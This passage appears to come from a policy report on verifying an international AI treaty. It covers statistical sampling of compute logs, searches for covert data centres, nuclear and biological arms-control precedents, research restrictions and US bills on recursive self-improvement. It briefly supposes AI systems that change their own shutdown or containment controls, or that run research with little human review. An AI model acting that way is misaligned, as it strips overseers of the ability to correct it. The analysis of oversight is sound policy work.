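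After the month ends, the inspectors choose segments of the logged work at random. Suppose the segments are of equal size and the operator has falsified a share *f* of them, for instance by recording training as inference. A single check misses the falsified segments with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

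1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 1% and *n* is 300, the chance of catching falsification is about 95%. At this site 1% of a month's work is roughly one run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so 300 checks would be a useful test. Inspectors need more checks as the falsified share shrinks, but not as the total number of segments grows. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that inspectors would need 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of catching falsification of 0.1%. An operator who spread the same forbidden run over a year would use about 0.08% of the site's capacity, and inspectors would need about 3,800 checks for a 95% chance of catching it.

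The formula holds only if the log is complete. Inspectors cannot sample a job that the operator never recorded, so they also need power measurements and chip-hour accounts to look for missing work. The segments must also be chosen at random, and the operator must learn which ones were chosen only after committing to the hashes. Otherwise the operator could prepare honest records for the segments it expected the inspectors to pick.

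The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every falsified segment they check. If they recognised only half, 300 checks would catch the operator about 78% of the time. Inspectors might also accuse an honest operator. If technical faults caused one honest segment in a thousand not to match, 300 checks would produce at least one mismatch about 26% of the time.

The operator next loads the data for the chosen segments into a computer system with no outside connection. The system recomputes the hashes to confirm that the data is genuine, repeats the work, and releases only an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as whether any segment involved training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the inspectors supply and secure the computers so that they can trust the answer. The operator would control the room's communications and search people as they leave, so that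 no secrets get out.

Where to put these computers also depends on trust. The working draft proposes keeping all confidential data, even when encrypted, inside the inspected facility, which a military operator would probably prefer. A neutral data centre, built and guarded by both sides, could serve many sites, but governments would have to send their secrets to it.

If every segment matches and the accounts add up, the inspectors report no sign of a violation, with as much confidence as their sample allows. A mismatch would lead to an investigation, because a hardware fault or software error can look like cheating. The working draft says that both sides must agree beforehand on a series of further disclosures that ends by establishing whether the mismatch was an error or an intentional breach. Inspectors might ask for an explanation, then more data, then a temporary shutdown of part of the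 site.

A 95% chance of detection will deter a government only if the expected penalty outweighs what it hopes to gain.

### Whether the technology is ready

The most extensive study of what governments could verify is *Verification for International AI Governance*, which Harack, Trager and colleagues published through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025. They examined five kinds of agreement, under which governments would transfer AI knowledge, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources in a joint project, prepare for emergencies, or regulate AI development and use. They judged that governments could already verify pooling, and could also verify transfers if the sender could tolerate some risk of misuse. They thought governments could not yet verify regulation of what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They rated emergency detection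 only a "maybe" even after that effort.

Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would hold in difficult conditions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms might quickly make a given amount of compute more powerful, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work.

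They found that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some would need large investments. For data centres, they proposed purpose-built monitoring hardware and a neutral data centre for confidential checks. They also found that some activities would remain very hard to verify, especially the detailed behaviour of AI in weapons and other mobile devices. They concluded that research and policy work now could make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

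Other experts are less confident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verifying the absence of large training runs appears difficult, because repeating work to check it requires computers that both sides trust, and a determined cheater could defeat many of the other methods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reported no consensus on whether verification hardware could work between rival governments, with expert estimates ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility." The Oxford study's more optimistic conclusion depends on an effort that governments have not yet begun on the scale required.

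The table shows how far each method had come by late 2026.

| Method | Stage of development | What deployment would take |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and repeated work | Pilot under construction | A few years for a full system with a neutral data centre |
| Bandwidth limits | Proposal | Changes to connections at each site |
| Hashing traffic in and out | Design, with the complete device untested | A small engineering team for a few months to build a demonstration device |
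| Power meter for a whole building | Tests on simulated data | Meters on existing supply cables, protected against tampering |
| Power probe on each chip | Laboratory test on one H200 | Possibly millions of probes and continuous monitoring on site |
| Attestation with existing chip features | Available in some leading chips, but probably not secure against a major government | Inspection and monitoring of the hardware |
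| New security features in chips | Research | Several years before enough chips have them |

Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design and install monitoring devices outside the chip in as little as several months of focused work. The working draft aims for a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the chips it monitors. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, 1% would be $30 million. No one has yet shown that a complete system can meet these targets.

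Field trials have been small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's own pilot, which records network traffic and reruns work on a single rack of H200s. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring devices on racks of H100 servers and publishes both its failures and its successes. These trials can show which devices are easy to fool, but not how often accidental faults would trigger an investigation across hundreds of thousands of chips.

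Some advocates argue that governments need not wait for verification technology to mature, because inspectors with physical access could do much of the checking. MIRI makes this argument about counting chips, but it is weaker for checking what the chips are running. Inspectors can install meters, guard the cables and make sure that nobody replaces a monitoring device, which reduces the need for tamper-proof chips. But they cannot tell by looking at a rack whether it is training a model. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, thought that inspections would probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept activity logs. If governments signed an agreement before those logs were trustworthy, they might have to fall back on the MIRI draft's rule that operators switch the chips off, and the public would lose the use of existing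 models on them.

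## Finding secret projects

A government could accept meters and inspectors at every declared data centre and still break an agreement by training a model elsewhere, such as in a new building or a converted bunker. It could also hide the training at a site that inspectors already visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that an operator could mix unreported chips in with the reported ones, keep them in a secret room, or move them around during an inspection.

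Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long a covert data centre of a given size could stay hidden. The closest work addresses size and time separately. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out which search methods stop working as a site shrinks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long a project with a small stock of hidden chips would need to gain a decisive advantage.

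### What shows from outside

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten found that this clue disappears at smaller sites.

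| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Little else of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit rests on one test, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer used software to look for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The limit also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the data centre. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think that searchers could not fully rule out even a site with 100,000 chips, though it would be difficult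 to conceal.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging promising because heat is hard to mask, but they also list ways to evade it, such as building underground or releasing the heat into a large body of water. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, Satellite Vu claims that its thermal images, which have a resolution of 3.5 metres, often show a data centre starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. Satellite Vu sells these images, and its claim concerns sites that its customers already know of. Finding an unknown site among thousands of warm buildings is harder.

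Electricity records offer another clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night and most commercial buildings do not. But cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand, and the U.S. government has identified 137 of them, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW. Small sites are also hard to pick out, since a 100-chip site uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. Foreign governments would also need the utility's cooperation, or spies, to see the records. A state could avoid the grid altogether by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

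Civilian researchers already do some of this work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says it finds data centres through news, satellite imagery and its own earlier research, then estimates their size from sources such as permits and company disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee, with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies. Outsiders can therefore catch a false claim about a known site, but they rely heavily on what owners publish, and a government hiding a project would not publish such details. For example, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an assessment that 110,000 chips were running at one site, based on turbines that looked connected and on earlier tweets from Elon Musk.

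### Purchases, staff and whistleblowers

Investigators can also search for the purchases a secret project has to make. Chip inventories would show that some chips were missing, but not where they had gone. Customs officers might notice a region importing far more AI hardware than its declared data centres need. Banks might report unusual payments, and investigators could look for large orders of other data-centre equipment. Shell companies can disguise such purchases, and a country that makes its own chips, or has kept enough old ones, leaves fewer records abroad.

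The movements of skilled people can also point to a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. Intelligence agencies could similarly watch for AI researchers who suddenly leave their jobs or stop publishing. A halt in publishing would be a weaker clue today, because the leading AI companies already leave much of their research unpublished.

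Whistleblowers can reveal what the chips are used for, which satellites cannot. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect people who report violations. Wasil and colleagues suggest also paying them, as the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement in 2016.

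An engineer at a guarded military site may have no safe way to contact anyone about a secret project, and the state may hold the engineer's family responsible for doing so. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors regularly interview staff in person. However, inspectors can interview only people they know about, and a smaller project has fewer people who might talk.

### Adding up weak evidence

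Each of these methods can fail, so inspectors would have to compare their results. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks three streams of information against one another: what a state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including news and scientific papers (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Software adds new public items to the agency's database twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard them. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a similar public database for AI because they would not need any government's permission.

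Suppose that five sources of evidence each have a 15% chance per year of exposing a secret project. The 15% is only for illustration. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

and within two years it is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

Five fairly poor sources would together make a good one if they failed independently, but real sources tend to fail together. A government that buries its data centre and runs its own generators hides it from both satellites and grid records. Putting the project in a closed military town makes it harder both to recruit informants and to hear from whistleblowers.

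Suppose instead that half of all secret projects are careless, so that each source has a 25% chance per year of exposing one, and half are careful, so that each source has only a 5% chance. The average is still 15%, but the chance of exposing a randomly chosen project falls to 49% in one year and 67% in two. For a careful project, it is only 40% after two years. More than nine in ten of the projects still secret after two years would be careful ones. Two years without finding a project would be much less reassuring than the simple formula implies.

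Searchers also have to cope with false alarms, which can outnumber real detections even when a method seems accurate, because innocent sites are so much more common than illicit ones. If five of 1,000 suspect sites are illicit, a method that flags 90% of illicit sites and 5% of innocent ones would flag, on average, 4.5 illicit sites and about 50 innocent ones. Only about one alarm in 12 would be real.

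A second, equally accurate check that measured something different would leave about four illicit sites and two or three innocent ones flagged. If both checks relied on cooling equipment, they would flag the same supermarkets. The last step would usually be a visit, which governments are reluctant to demand. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection. But acting without good evidence can be far worse than hesitating. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programmes that inspectors later confirmed had ended years earlier.

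### Soviet germs, Iraqi uranium and underground tests

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody could go and check. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

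The programme kept its main secrets for about 15 years despite its huge staff and a fatal accident, which is reason for some caution about the argument that somebody always talks. A covert AI project might be easier to spot in one respect. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, whereas a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is large and distinctive. Finding the cluster would still not prove that anyone was using it for forbidden training.

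Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. During the 1980s Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors discovered the extent of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them access to the whole country.

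Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each country can choose to accept. It requires broader reports and gives inspectors access to more places, including some undeclared ones. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for dust, in which a laboratory may find traces of enriched uranium years later. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites IAEA assessments of about a 90% chance of detection and notes that the Iraqi and North Korean programmes both began before 1991. The 90% figure is hard to test because nobody can count the programmes that inspectors missed.

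An AI agreement that gave inspectors access only to declared data centres would repeat the mistake governments made with nuclear inspections in Iraq. But access to other sites would help less than it does in nuclear inspections, because AI training leaves nothing like the radioactive dust those inspectors can test for. If the owner removed the chips and wiped the drives beforehand, inspectors might find only an empty building with an unusually large power supply.

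The 1963 test ban shows how governments can reach agreement by leaving out what they cannot verify. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban required on-site inspections. Daley recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. He argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, since neither came from a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both kept testing underground for almost three decades.

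By analogy, governments could ban the largest training runs, which they can detect fairly well, and allow smaller ones. They would get a treaty sooner, but development could continue through the smaller runs. To cover smaller sites too, they would have to agree on how many inspections to allow. At seven visits a year, inspectors would need nearly eight years to check the 54 alarms in the earlier example.

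Opponents of a complete test ban also argued that a country could cheat by setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity, which would muffle it. The method was real, but experts disagreed about how practical it was. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, where anyone who dislikes a treaty can describe a possible way to evade it and demand more intrusive monitoring. More monitoring would make the other side more afraid of espionage and less willing to sign.

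### Many small sites and better algorithms

A developer can split its chips among several sites. In distributed training, each group of chips works on part of the data and exchanges adjustments to the model with the other groups over the internet. Slow connections make this less efficient. If better methods made the loss of efficiency small, as Harack and colleagues assumed, inspectors would have to watch small data centres as well as large ones.

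The method exposed a weakness in the MIRI draft. The draft already banned training over a network of unregistered clusters, but an owner whose small cluster was discovered could simply deny that it belonged to one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) uses published experiments to simulate how well such networks would train at scales nobody has tried. As a result, MIRI added the limit on a cluster's memory to the original limit on its computing power. It estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires the evader to use five times as many sites.

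MIRI concludes that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, each of which technicians would have to visit, and that it would be very unlikely to stay secret. Inspecting one site might also produce evidence that led to the others. The argument is plausible for a frontier-scale run, though it comes from the organisation that wrote the treaty and depends on extrapolation. The chip accounts might not help much, because five chips at each of 20,000 sites would total 100,000, no more than the lowest of the smuggling estimates given earlier. Whistleblowers would be more important here than in almost any other case, but the Soviet example suggests that a state could keep them quiet for years.

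Better algorithms make secret projects harder to find, because they let a small site do the work of a large one. Suppose a forbidden project needs 10,000 H100s today, which is about the smallest site that satellites can reliably pick out. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, it would need about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four. By then, the project would almost fit in a shipping container instead of filling a building with unusual cooling towers. It would also need fewer staff and purchases, so people and records would provide less evidence, as would satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of declared data centres does.

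### Detecting cheating in time

Defenders of arms control have long argued that verification does not need to catch every violation. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze said verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. By that standard, an AI treaty could work despite a small hidden project, as long as other governments would find the project before it gave its owner a decisive advantage.

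Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for joint U.S.–Chinese control of AI, includes an estimate of what a secret project could achieve. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, reports that the group expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and other searches. Even if China hid the other 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, the group calculates that the project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

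The estimate depends on how many chips go untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might, which is 5% of the world's total and more than three times Plan A's share. How fast a small team could progress is even less certain, especially if it can use AI to do its research. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

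A project can also break the rules long before it becomes decisive. The data that Koopmanschap and Barten use attribute 1.12 million chips to China, so 1.5% would be about 17,000. If these were as fast as H100s and worked together, they would pass the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days and reach 10²⁶ in less than six months. Someone who worries mainly about the balance of power might accept that, but it would be harder to accept for Scher and colleagues, who set their limit low as a precaution.

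The chance of finding a secret project depends heavily on how long searchers have. If a hidden project could overtake its rivals in seven months, which is Finke's figure for the American lead, the five independent sources in the earlier example would have a 38% chance of exposing it first. Over ten years, those sources would almost certainly expose it. Even a careful project, with a 5% yearly risk from each source, would have a 92% chance of exposure over the same ten years.

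Governments would also need time to act on what they learned. The U.S. government took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed after opening its inquiry. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run gives a government information but no warning if the model has already been trained and copied. If inspectors find a secret uranium plant before it has made enough material for a bomb, closing the plant can still stop the programme. Closing a data centre would achieve much less once the finished model had been copied elsewhere.

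The AI Futures Project concludes that governments should treat an agreement as temporary and get what they want from it within a decade or two, before hidden chips and better algorithms erode its safety margin. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades, so its members would have to keep finding secret projects long after such projects could fit in an ordinary building.

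## Restricting research as well as training

A limit on training compute is useful only as long as dangerous models need a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 16 H100s, which the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, would take about two years to do a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP if it used a fast, less precise number format. If researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the same cluster could produce one in about ten weeks.

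Inspectors at data centres would probably miss the discovery of a new method, because researchers usually test such methods on small models first. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, reports that training its larger model took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The draft's monitoring starts at more than 400 times that amount, so limits on training alone would not have prevented the transformer's development.

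Scher and colleagues also worry about alternatives to deep learning, the method behind current models, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Some alternatives, such as systems modelled closely on the brain, might need far less compute. People learn from much less data than AI models do, so Scher and colleagues expect that much more efficient methods exist.

AI systems may also speed up the search for such methods. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI does more of the work. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but cautions that even full automation might only keep progress going at its current rate.

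The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models partly because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that those models could contribute much to building superintelligence. If METR's finding is right, that judgement may already be out of date, and a treaty signed now might have to restrict what existing models work on as well as what human researchers do.

### What the MIRI draft would restrict

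Article VIII of the draft covers training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop. It also covers methods for training outside monitored facilities, better ways of manufacturing AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The chip restrictions are partly meant to help inspectors, since a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

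Researchers could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate, as long as the work did not advance general capabilities. That boundary will sometimes be hard to find, because a better way to train a model on medical scans may also be a better way to train any model. The draft would have each government set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental advances of this kind.

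A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body, with a representative from each member, would decide which research is restricted. It would ban some of that research and class the rest as controlled, which scientists could continue if their government monitored the work and let the division review it. The division could revise these categories as circumstances changed. In the earlier version of the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency's head could revise them under the thirty-day emergency power described above, so a research project could become illegal overnight.

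The draft would bar members from assisting banned research anywhere, and it counts funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing as assistance. The list is long because a company might otherwise split a project among countries, for example by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

Each government would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in related fields and penalised violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their jobs, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. Evidence of forbidden research would also come from whistleblowers and from unfamiliar methods in training runs submitted for approval.

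Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can do frontier research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the technical basics. Officials could regularly interview 5,000 people, but not everyone able to test an idea on a home computer.

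The drafters would offer researchers incentives as well as threaten penalties. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, to make them less tempted to sell their skills. A similar programme for AI researchers would be much more expensive, because some earn millions of dollars a year.

### Proposals aimed at recursive self-improvement

Several American politicians want to ban or audit only the automation of AI research, which would leave human researchers largely free. None of their proposals is law.

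In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, responded to Amodei's essay on pacing by calling for a ban on self-improving AI. He considered it the "most obvious" step for Anthropic to take (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026). *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, based on CNBC's report of a summary. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

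Independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to that agency. Employees who disabled safeguards or activity logs would face criminal penalties. Khanna had not introduced the bill by mid-November, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described it as planned. He also wants a treaty with China that bans recursive self-improvement.

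Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, would make the ban permanent. *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026) sets out El-Sayed's campaign framework and defines recursive self-improvement as AI taking control of frontier AI research. An agency could allow automated research under Khanna's bill once it was satisfied with the safeguards, whereas El-Sayed's framework would presumably require Congress to change the law first, even if scientists agreed that they had found a safe method.

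Khanna also co-sponsors the Sanders–Casar bill. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Casar as saying the bill would pause AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans." The phrase "instead of humans" might exempt tools that only help human researchers. But the law firm Crowell & Moring lists the ability to accelerate AI research among the bill's criteria for superintelligence, and a good coding assistant might already meet that criterion.

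Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act to allow recursive self-improvement but require companies to disclose it and submit to audits, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her Republican co-author had not yet accepted the changes. The version introduced in July already required developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on internal models that show, unprompted, that they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have companies report "unsafe recursive self-improvement."

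These duties would give officials information they now lack, and a company unsure whether a rule applied could simply file a report. But if a report showed that a dangerous process was under way, officials would need some other power to stop it.

### Telling automated research from coding assistance

Khanna describes his target as "AI that can train itself" and says nobody can build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. That description already partly fits ordinary practice, in which software adjusts a model's weights without human help, and models write training examples and grade answers. A law that covered all of this would stop much of the industry. If it covered only research with no human involvement, a company could avoid the law by having someone approve each experiment.

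A programmer who asks an AI model to fix a bug is clearly using a coding assistant. An AI system that chooses experiments, runs them and uses the results to train its successor without human review is clearly doing automated research. Most difficult cases fall between these two. Suppose a system proposes 200 experiments overnight, and a researcher spends an hour the next morning reviewing them and approves 190. The records would list a person's approval for every experiment run, even though the researcher had an average of 18 seconds to consider each proposal.

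The other part of Khanna's ban, which covers systems that change their own shutdown controls, should be easier to enforce. Such a change is a specific act that secure logs could record.

IFP suggests measures that would help with the harder cases. Companies would publish how much compute they use for experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people, the size and complexity of the tasks they give AI, and how often a person reviews or corrects each kind of task. They would also disclose how their research staff and their use of AI for research are changing, how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, and what is driving their progress. Benchmarks would separately test whether AI can write code, plan and run experiments, and manage a research team.

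A company could manipulate any one of these figures. If AI designed 100 experiments of 10²² FLOP each and people designed one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, AI-designed work would account for only about 1% of the compute, even though AI designed 100 of the 101 projects. Frequent human reviews would be just as misleading if most lasted 18 seconds. Auditors would need to compare several measures and talk to the researchers.

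IFP does not want the law to require companies to publish these measures. It would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management and incident reporting, and have the government's AI testing centre develop guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk and required levels of human oversight. This would avoid a mandate based on untested measures. But a company could stop publishing just as its figures became alarming, so a binding threshold would need compulsory reporting, at least to the government.

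A ban could allow AI to help with research but require approval before AI systems choose and run experiments that together exceed a set amount of compute. Regulators would have to add up the compute used in many small experiments, since each might fall far below any training threshold. They would also have to define what counts as serious human review.

### Research, code and the First Amendment

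The First Amendment protects scientists' freedom to publish and teach, and a treaty would not remove that protection. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court's leading opinion said that an international agreement cannot override the Constitution. Congress has much more power to forbid an experiment than to forbid publishing a paper about it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the closest American precedent for a ban on publishing research. It defined "restricted data" as all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except what the government decided was safe to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. A physicist who worked out a weapon design without seeing a government document would have created restricted data and could go to prison for passing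 it on. Congress could try to apply the same rule to training methods that greatly reduce the need for compute.

The government tested the nuclear rule in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the article contained restricted data. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred publication because he feared that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. About six months later, while the case was on appeal, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

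The case offers only limited support for a ban on AI papers. It produced one preliminary order from a trial court, and that order concerned a weapon whose effects were well known. A more efficient training method would have many lawful uses, and the government would have to argue that publishing it might contribute to a disaster after several further steps.

*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* concerned an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish with a paper explaining it. The government required an export licence for encryption software, even if he only posted it online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected speech. The panel objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline for a decision and no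 adequate court review.

The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. Another appeals court also held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001 a third court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. By that reasoning, the government would have a better chance of restricting working training software or model weights than a paper explaining the idea behind them.

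A ban on an activity is more likely to survive in court than a ban on speech. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government can restrict conduct that is partly expressive if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than it needs to. Congress could argue that a ban on large training runs, or on letting AI systems run experiments unsupervised, controls what machines do and leaves people free to write what they like. A developer might reply that writing and running code is also expression. That argument would probably be weaker against a rule that applied to every program using more than a set amount of compute, whatever ideas it expressed.

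A ban on publication would face the Supreme Court's strong presumption against stopping speech in advance, which defeated the government's attempt to block the Pentagon Papers in 1971. Punishing authors afterwards would also be hard to defend, since the law would single out their papers by subject. In 2010 the Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, but it stressed that people could still speak independently. Congress might therefore be able to forbid Americans to help a particular foreign superintelligence project, but it probably could not forbid them to give a public lecture on training AI efficiently.

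The United States would probably have to attach a reservation to the MIRI draft's clause on teaching and publishing. It made a similar reservation to an article banning war propaganda when it joined the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1992. The government could also refuse to fund restricted research without banning it, as Scher and colleagues suggest for a first step. Refusing funds is legally easier, but it would have little effect on private companies, which pay for most frontier AI research.

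A ban on experiments would also leave less to publish. Theoretical work would remain legal if Congress banned only experiments, but researchers could not easily show that a new training method worked without trying it. A publication ban would mainly affect universities and independent developers, who have the strongest claims to free speech, because the leading companies already keep much of their work secret.

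### Safety research, surveillance and ideas already known

A research ban could harm safety research, because the same method can make a model both safer and more useful. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow human wishes. This training then helped turn models that only continued text into popular chatbots. Under the MIRI draft, officials might have classed the method as restricted because it made general-purpose models more capable. They could allow similar work as controlled research, but Article VIII does not list safety research among its examples of what is permitted.

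A ban on automated research could stop safety work like the open-ended project in which Anthropic's models outperformed two human researchers. Khanna's agency could approve such work, but a permanent ban without exceptions would end it. Scher and colleagues, who doubt that alignment research can rely on AI, would accept that loss.

Monitoring scientists could also drive some of them away. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California whom officials suspected of communist ties. After five years under restrictions, he left for China, where he led its missile programme. Under the MIRI draft, scientists would face similar rules in every member country, but some might still move to non-members or avoid the monitored fields. The draft allows a researcher's home government to oversee interviews and requires officials to keep as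 much sensitive information confidential as possible. An American might still be reluctant to answer Chinese officials' questions about work for a former employer.

Thousands of people already know how to train a large model, and governments cannot recall the published papers, which anyone can download. Scher and colleagues reply that a ban would still greatly slow the work, even if a few people continued in secret, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This argument is persuasive for large projects, which need money and staff, but less so for a small team exploring an alternative to deep learning on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a team would be hard to find.

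### The limits biologists accepted

Biologists have accepted limits on their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions, but that the most dangerous experiments should still not be done. In 1976 the U.S. National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines for research it funded, then relaxed them over the next few years as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than feared.

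Asilomar shows that scientists in a competitive field will stop for a while when respected colleagues ask them to. But the full pause lasted only about seven months, and most of the researchers depended on public grants. The MIRI draft proposes a halt that could last for decades and would apply to companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars.

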